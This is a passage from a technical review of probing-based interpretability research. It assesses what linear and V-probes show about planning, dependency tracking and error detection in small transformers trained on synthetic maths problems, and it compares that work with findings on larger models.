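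Wrong answers are harder to explain. In each wrong solution, Ye and colleagues found the first parameter that the model computed wrongly. They kept the cases where that parameter was not ready or not necessary, and checked what the probes predicted just before the model wrote it. On problems with 20 operations and the question last, the can_next probe correctly classed the parameter as not ready in 75.8 per cent of cases (172 of 227), and the nece_next probe correctly classed it as unnecessary in 52.2 per cent (119 of 228). Both probes are right more than 99 per cent of the time over all parameters, so their errors are more common where the model goes wrong.

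Part 2.1 attributes the model's errors mainly to these false predictions in its internal states. The numbers only partly support this. At least one probe was wrong in between 48 and 72 per cent of cases, depending on how much the two probes' errors overlap. In the rest, both probes were right and the model still wrote the wrong step. The explanation fits the hard problems better, because the nece_next probe was right in only 41 to 47 per cent of those cases. Part 2.2 of the series examines how models can learn to correct such errors.

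### Depth

Ye and colleagues also compared models of different depths and widths. A wide model, with 4 layers and hidden states of 1,920 numbers, solved 27.3 per cent of hard problems with 32 operations and the question last. A deep model, with 20 layers and hidden states of 576 numbers, solved 87.4 per cent of them, though it was about half the size.

To find out why, they ran the nece probe on every layer of the deep models and sorted the necessary parameters by their distance from the question, counted in arrows. In the three-variable example, X is one arrow away from Y. In early layers, the probe was accurate only for parameters close to the question, and in deeper layers it identified more distant ones. This would be expected if the model traces the dependencies backwards from the question through successive layers. Even when the model writes out the solution, it has to trace the chain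 back before it can choose the first step.

The authors note that if the training solutions spelled out the backward search ("to find Y, I need X"), the model could do that search in writing and would need less depth. They also note that an eight-step search does not require eight layers, since a single layer might perform several steps, perhaps less accurately.

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, argues in *An Ill-Designed Study of Math Word Problems in Large Language Models* (2024) that these disclaimers leave nothing of interest. They do mean that nobody can calculate a model's longest possible chain of reasoning from its number of layers. But the deep model measurably outperformed a wide one twice its size, at least on this task. The conference slides make the stronger claim that this result refutes OpenAI's finding that only size matters. According to the full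 paper, however, the effect might not show in a model's average performance on ordinary training text, because maths makes up a tiny share of that text.

### Davis's other objections

Davis accepts that the model learns to write the shortest solutions, and finds this rather interesting. He says he did not examine the probing method. He criticizes what the authors conclude from it.

The nece probe gives evidence that the whole list of necessary parameters is available before the model starts writing, which the written solution cannot show. He argues that this planning result adds nothing, because a model couldn't reliably write the shortest solution without having worked it out beforehand. This is mostly right, but the model needs only one suitable parameter at a time, so it could in principle work out each step as it came to it.

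Puduppully and colleagues instead challenge the premise that short solutions are evidence of planning. They argue that a model that always headed for the usual end point would produce short solutions too. To test this, they resampled the questions of problems with 6 to 15 irrelevant sentences each. Among correctly answered problems with 20 operations, the share with a needless step rose from 1.3 to 9.6 per cent. The rise shows some reliance on habit, but a model that merely headed for the usual end point could not have avoided needless steps in the other 90 per cent or so.

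Another dispute concerns the dep probe, which is accurate even for parameters that have nothing to do with the answer. Ye and colleagues call this a skill beyond what the training data requires, and suggest it may be an early sign of general intelligence. Davis replies that the model learns to predict the next token, and that information about which parameters depend on which probably helps with that.

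When the question comes last, Allen-Zhu has a strong case that the model has to prepare for any question that might follow. Putting the question first tests whether this is the only reason the model works out dependencies, because the model then has the question from the start. If it were the only reason, the dep probe should do much worse on unnecessary parameters, but its accuracy on them stays between 97.8 and 99.4 per cent on medium problems and between 98.8 and 99.6 per cent on hard ones.

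This only partly answers the objection. The sentences come in random order, so the model may reach "E = 3 + X" before it reaches the definition of Y. At that point E might still turn out to be necessary, so it makes sense to work out what E depends on even when the question is known. The skill may therefore help the model predict the solutions.

Davis also says that the paper describes the model's mistakes and roughly when they arise, but does not explain them. This criticism is fair, because a false nece prediction may precede a needless step, but something must have caused the false prediction. The habit that Puduppully and colleagues identified is closer to an explanation, though it covers only needless steps, not wrong answers.

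His main complaint is that the problems are unnatural. The sentences are close to gibberish, they all follow a few patterns, and under arithmetic modulo 23, seven children with 20 cookies each have two cookies in total. In his view, a transformer trained only on such text is not a language model. He grants that if such a transformer can do something, a large language model might too.

Recent evidence suggests that large models often don't plan this way. *No Global Plan in Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that the hidden states of large language models mainly support the next local step of their reasoning. Early hidden states gave a rough indication of the final answer on simple tasks, but this signal nearly vanished on harder tasks that needed several explicit steps. The iGSM model had a much narrower task. It was trained on tens of millions of sequences in a single format, and every solution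 left out unnecessary steps, as a planned solution would.

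## What the probes establish and how they relate to other interpretability research

A probe with 99 per cent accuracy shows that a classifier can predict something from a model's hidden states. Claiming that the model knows this information, or plans with it, requires three further assumptions: the probe reads the answer from the hidden states rather than learning to compute it, the answer was there before anyone asked for it, and the model uses it.

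### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to check whether a probe has learned the task on its own. They trained a probe to predict parts of speech from the language model ELMo. They then gave every distinct word a random tag and trained the same kind of probe to predict those tags. Because the tags are random, the probe has to memorise the tag for each word. They call the gap between the two accuracies the probe's selectivity.

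A linear probe got 97.2 per cent of the real tags right and 71.2 per cent of the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network got 97.3 and 92.8 per cent, for a selectivity of 4.5. The linear probe also memorised a good deal, but the network could learn almost any tagging, so its success with the real tags tells us little about ELMo.

Control tasks are still in use, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents them as a baseline for probes. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that choosing probes for selectivity favours those that are bad at memorising, even though a more complex probe is less likely to misrepresent what the model has learned. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case where control tasks seem to mislead. Its probe, which adds a trained prompt to the model's input, scored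 74.5 per cent on random tags and would have ranked as the least selective in the comparison, although other tests suggested the opposite. The paper explains that the hidden states may themselves help with random tags, in which case the score isn't due to the probe alone. The same could happen with the nearly linear probes, because they also change the model's input, and the whole frozen network then processes that change.

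A control task would add little for the biographies, because Part 3.1 tests its probes only on people left out of the probes' training data. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, most test words also appeared in the training data, so a probe could score well by memorising them.

The comparison between models is even more convincing. When applied early in a biography, the employer probe fails on the unaugmented model and succeeds on the model trained with varied biographies. The probe's design and training are the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the models and their texts. Allen-Zhu and Li also gave the failing probes more freedom by adding small trainable updates to the model's attention layers, but accuracy did not rise significantly.

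For V-probing, the held-out solution templates rule out memorised solutions, and the comparison with a random-weight model shows that the probe can't compute the probed information without a trained network. However, the trained network might compute this information only when it is probed.

### Answers worked out on demand

To probe for whether a quantity E is necessary, the experimenter appends E's name to the problem. The new tokens pass through every layer, and at each layer they can attend to the entire problem. The network may therefore work out whether E is necessary only when the name appears, rather than while reading the problem.

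Comparing the trained model with a random-weight model cannot exclude this. The random-weight model has never learned how the quantities relate, so it would fail whether the trained model had worked out the answer early or late. Ye, Allen-Zhu and colleagues are right to infer from the comparison that the signal comes from the pretrained weights. But those weights contain skills that the model can apply at any time, so the comparison doesn't support their stronger claim that the model has the full list of necessary parameters by the end of the question.

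Part 2.2 of the series suggests that naming a parameter sets off new computation. A model may start to compute a parameter that isn't ready, and its hidden states then show that something is wrong. The paper's explanation is that the model turns to the actual computation only after writing the parameter's name, and attention can then detect that some of the inputs are missing. A V-probe supplies a name in much the same way.

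The probe finds more distant parameters in deeper layers, but this also does not settle whether the model traced the dependencies while reading the question or began only at the appended name. One would expect this pattern in either case. In the first case, it would arise because each layer of the appended name can draw only on the layer below it in the earlier text.

The best reply to this objection comes from the model's own solutions. No name is appended when the model chooses its first step, yet on ordinary questions it almost always chooses a useful one. It must have some information about what is necessary by then, though not necessarily the full list the paper claims. A stricter probe could let the appended name attend only to the last token of the question, so that it could use a finished list but could not attend to the rest of the problem to make one.

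P-probing largely avoids the difficulty because it reads the hidden state at a word already in the biography, and the only change to the input is the small embedding update.

### What a failed probe means

When a probe fails, the information may still be somewhere the probe does not read. P-probes and Q-probes read only the last layer, and by then the model may have discarded information that an earlier layer held. The layer-copying experiment by Dai and colleagues suggests that this can happen in practice.

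In the unaugmented model, at least, the failure goes beyond the last layer. Allen-Zhu and Li also tried full fine-tuning, which can change every layer and so could have brought out a fact left unused in a middle layer, but the model still failed on questions about people left out of the fine-tuning questions. The failed probes suggest that the name alone does not make the facts available, but they do not show that the model lacks the facts, since it can recite the biographies.

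Allen-Zhu and Li's other main evidence is that Q-probing accuracy closely follows question-answering accuracy. Some of this agreement is expected because the two methods are similar. Both start from the same pretrained model, train on half of the people to map names to attributes, and are tested on the other half. For the main question-answering results, the fine-tuning consisted of low-rank updates to the embeddings and attention layers, so it is similar to the probe but somewhat more powerful. If a fact is hard to retrieve from a name, both methods are likely to fail.

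The close match between the Q-probing and fine-tuning results suggests that, in these small models, the name alone is enough to retrieve a fact such as the person's employer. If words in the question, such as "Which company", had also been necessary, fine-tuning would have worked where Q-probing failed. Allen-Zhu and Li also infer that the model doesn't combine information from different positions at the last layer to extract a fact. Their probe shows only that this combination is unnecessary, since the model may have more than one way to retrieve the same fact.

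### Testing whether the model uses the information

A hidden state can contain information that has no effect on what the model writes. Researchers usually test for an effect by causal intervention, which means changing the hidden state while the model is running and checking whether the output changes. In the example with X, E and Y, they could alter the hidden states so that the probe classified E as necessary. The information would be affecting the model's choice of steps if the model then began to compute E, but not if it still went straight from X to Y.

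The series does not run this test. It varies the training data instead, which is also an intervention, and a well-controlled one. Training on reworded and shuffled biographies makes facts easier both to probe and to extract with questions. But the change in training data could produce each effect separately, so the experiment can't show that the first causes the second.

Other researchers have combined probes with interventions on arithmetic problems in which one variable depends on another. They trained probes to predict each variable's value at every layer and every point in the text. Before the model began writing its reasoning, the probes could read values that took one step to compute. Values that took several steps became readable only as the model wrote. The researchers then altered hidden states after the model had written out its reasoning. Altering them at the written steps could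 change the final answer, but altering them at the original problem could not. Each written step depended mainly on the one before it.

This is compatible with the finding that the iGSM model plans before it writes, because the arithmetic probes looked for the values of variables, while the planning claim is about which variables matter. Working out that Y depends on X and not on E requires no arithmetic. The iGSM model could therefore decide in advance which variables to compute and still need to write each step to get their values. The value probe in Part 2.1 fits this account, because its correct answer for any parameter that the solution has not yet reached is "not yet computed". The arithmetic study also provides causal evidence that the written steps matter, but no paper in the series provides equivalent evidence for the plan.

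### Acting on an internal error signal

In Part 2.2, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) apply a probe to the most common mistake in iGSM solutions, which is starting to compute a parameter before its inputs are available. Part 2.1 showed that the can_next probe detects many of these mistakes. Allen-Zhu and colleagues call this pattern "regretful", but it requires only a hidden state from which a classifier can detect the error.

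They ran the probe after every sentence of a solution. Whenever it signalled an error, the model went back to the end of the previous sentence and tried again with random sampling, up to ten times per solution. On medium problems with 23 operations and the question last, accuracy rose from 78 to 80 per cent. Beam search, which keeps several candidate solutions going at once, did slightly worse than this even with 32 candidates. A perfect error detector improved accuracy much more.

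The paper describes that gap as the difference between 99 and 100 per cent accuracy, but on the steps that matter, the probe misses between a quarter and two-fifths of the errors. Retrying also gives the model more chances to make an error that the probe misses.

The experiment shows that the error signal is useful. It is also the clearest case in the series of information that a probe can read but the model does not use. The model was trained only on correct solutions, could not take back a sentence, and continued with the wrong step.

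To teach models to correct mistakes, the researchers trained new ones on solutions with deliberate errors. Each error named a parameter that could not yet be computed, followed by a special marker for going back, and then the solution continued. With a 50 per cent chance of an error at each step, accuracy on the same 23-operation problems rose from 78 to about 94 per cent, even though the new models saw fewer problems because the amount of training text was kept the same. The new models also did not learn to make many errors. One trained with a 20 per cent chance of an error at each step went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average.

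Error correction was much harder to add to a trained model than error detection, for which a V-probe is enough. When the authors fine-tuned a model trained on error-free solutions on the new data with low-rank updates, accuracy did not improve significantly, and the smallest updates made it worse. Full fine-tuning worked but needed about as much computation as training on the new data from the start. The authors suggest that after a mistake the model has to revise its internal computation to find another step, but they did not probe for this.

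Similar error signals exist in larger models. Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater* cites 2025 work in which researchers used models' hidden states during reasoning to decode whether an answer was correct and how uncertain the model was.

### Probing larger models

Ye, Allen-Zhu and colleagues do not claim that their findings apply directly to large models, but they point out that GPT-4, when given iGSM problems, also computed unnecessary parameters and tried to compute others before they were ready. This is weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because two systems can make the same mistake for different reasons, and the researchers could not probe GPT-4.

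A further risk in probing a large model is that the probe can detect the format of a task rather than how the model reasons, as Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) show in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*. They gave Qwen3-14B, an open 14-billion-parameter model, 250 questions from each of three benchmarks, meant to test deduction, induction and abduction (choosing the best explanation for some observations). At layer 32 of 40, a linear probe identified the type of reasoning with 100 per cent accuracy. This does not establish that the model reasons in three distinct ways, because the probe could be relying on differences in format between the benchmarks.

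But each type of reasoning came from a different benchmark, with its own vocabulary and layout, so the probe might have recognised the benchmark rather than the type of reasoning. The researchers removed from the hidden states whatever they could predict from the benchmark, the number of answer options and the length of the response. The probe's accuracy then fell to 33.5 per cent, where chance is 33.3 per cent.

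This result is less conclusive than the paper's title suggests. Because each benchmark stood for one type of reasoning, removing all trace of the benchmark also removes any average difference between the types. A linear probe would then fail even if the model did represent the types. The study does establish that the original score of 100 per cent was not evidence of separate reasoning modes.

Sahoo and colleagues also intervened by shifting the hidden states from the average for one type towards the average for another. Their measure of recovered accuracy was 40.0 per cent for these shifts and 31.7 per cent for random shifts of the same size. Five of the 20 random directions did at least as well as the targeted one. With so few comparisons, the test could easily have missed a modest effect.

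V-probing is better protected against this error. In one iGSM problem, X is necessary and E is not, so the format of the problem can't reveal the answer. The probe also does well on resampled questions. It could still be using a subtler clue, such as how often other sentences mention a parameter, but that clue would have to work on the resampled questions too.

Probes can still find some information about reasoning in large models, despite the task-format result. In *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, Jeong and colleagues (2026) distinguished between operations within a chain of reasoning, such as formulating the problem, breaking down a goal and making a deduction. They could do this in hidden states held out for testing, most clearly in the middle layers.

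The evidence for advance planning is weaker. *Reasoning as State Transition* (2026) compares what probes can read in large models with the accuracy of the models' written answers on four tasks. Post-training greatly improved the answers but did little to improve what probes could read at the start of reasoning. The hidden states changed substantially as the models reasoned. These results agree with the arithmetic study and with *No Global Plan in Chain-of-Thought*.

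### Circuits, and the case for controlled experiments

Many interpretability researchers try to trace the components that carry out a computation, often called a circuit. In Part 1, Allen-Zhu and Li discuss early examples of this work. Researchers at Anthropic had studied induction heads, which are parts of the attention mechanism that continue a repeated pattern. If "A B" appeared earlier and "A" has just appeared again, they predict "B". Other researchers had catalogued attention heads that copy or suppress names. Allen-Zhu and Li object that induction heads operate on the tokens of the input, and note that Anthropic's researchers acknowledged having no strong framework for explaining more abstract behaviour. Allen-Zhu and Li preferred artificial grammars because a textbook algorithm exists for parsing them, so they knew what to look for inside the model.

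In the abstract of a 2024 ICML tutorial, Allen-Zhu presents probing as an alternative to treating models as black boxes. He aims to find "universal laws of all LLMs", not facts about one version of GPT or Llama. *Interpretability through two lenses*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, describes a growing core of researchers who, inspired by biology, study existing models much as they would an organism, and argues that other approaches deserve more recognition. Allen-Zhu's is clearly one of these other approaches, since he trains models specifically for his experiments.

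Researchers have since used the biological approach to study planning. According to Latent.Space's *The Utility of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic published two papers on tracing circuits in March 2025. In one of them, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the researchers studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, then a commercial model, as it wrote rhyming couplets. They found that internal features for possible rhyme words were active before the model began the second line. When they suppressed the feature for one rhyme word or inserted another, the model wrote a line that led to a different ending.

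In this experiment, unlike in V-probing, the researchers found the planned word in the model's ordinary processing, without appending a query, and showed that changing it changed the text. But the plan was only a single word at the end of a line, which is much simpler than a list of a dozen or more interdependent quantities. The experiment shows that a production model can plan ahead and use the plan, but it doesn't show that large models map out a whole solution.

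*What's the difference*, a researcher's blog post, argues that a phenomenon found in small models but not large ones can still be worth studying, because it may share a cause with a different phenomenon in large models. This is a good argument for running experiments like Allen-Zhu's, but it isn't enough to establish a universal law. If large models don't plan whole solutions in advance, the iGSM result describes what a transformer can learn under favourable training, and researchers still have to find out when other models learn it.
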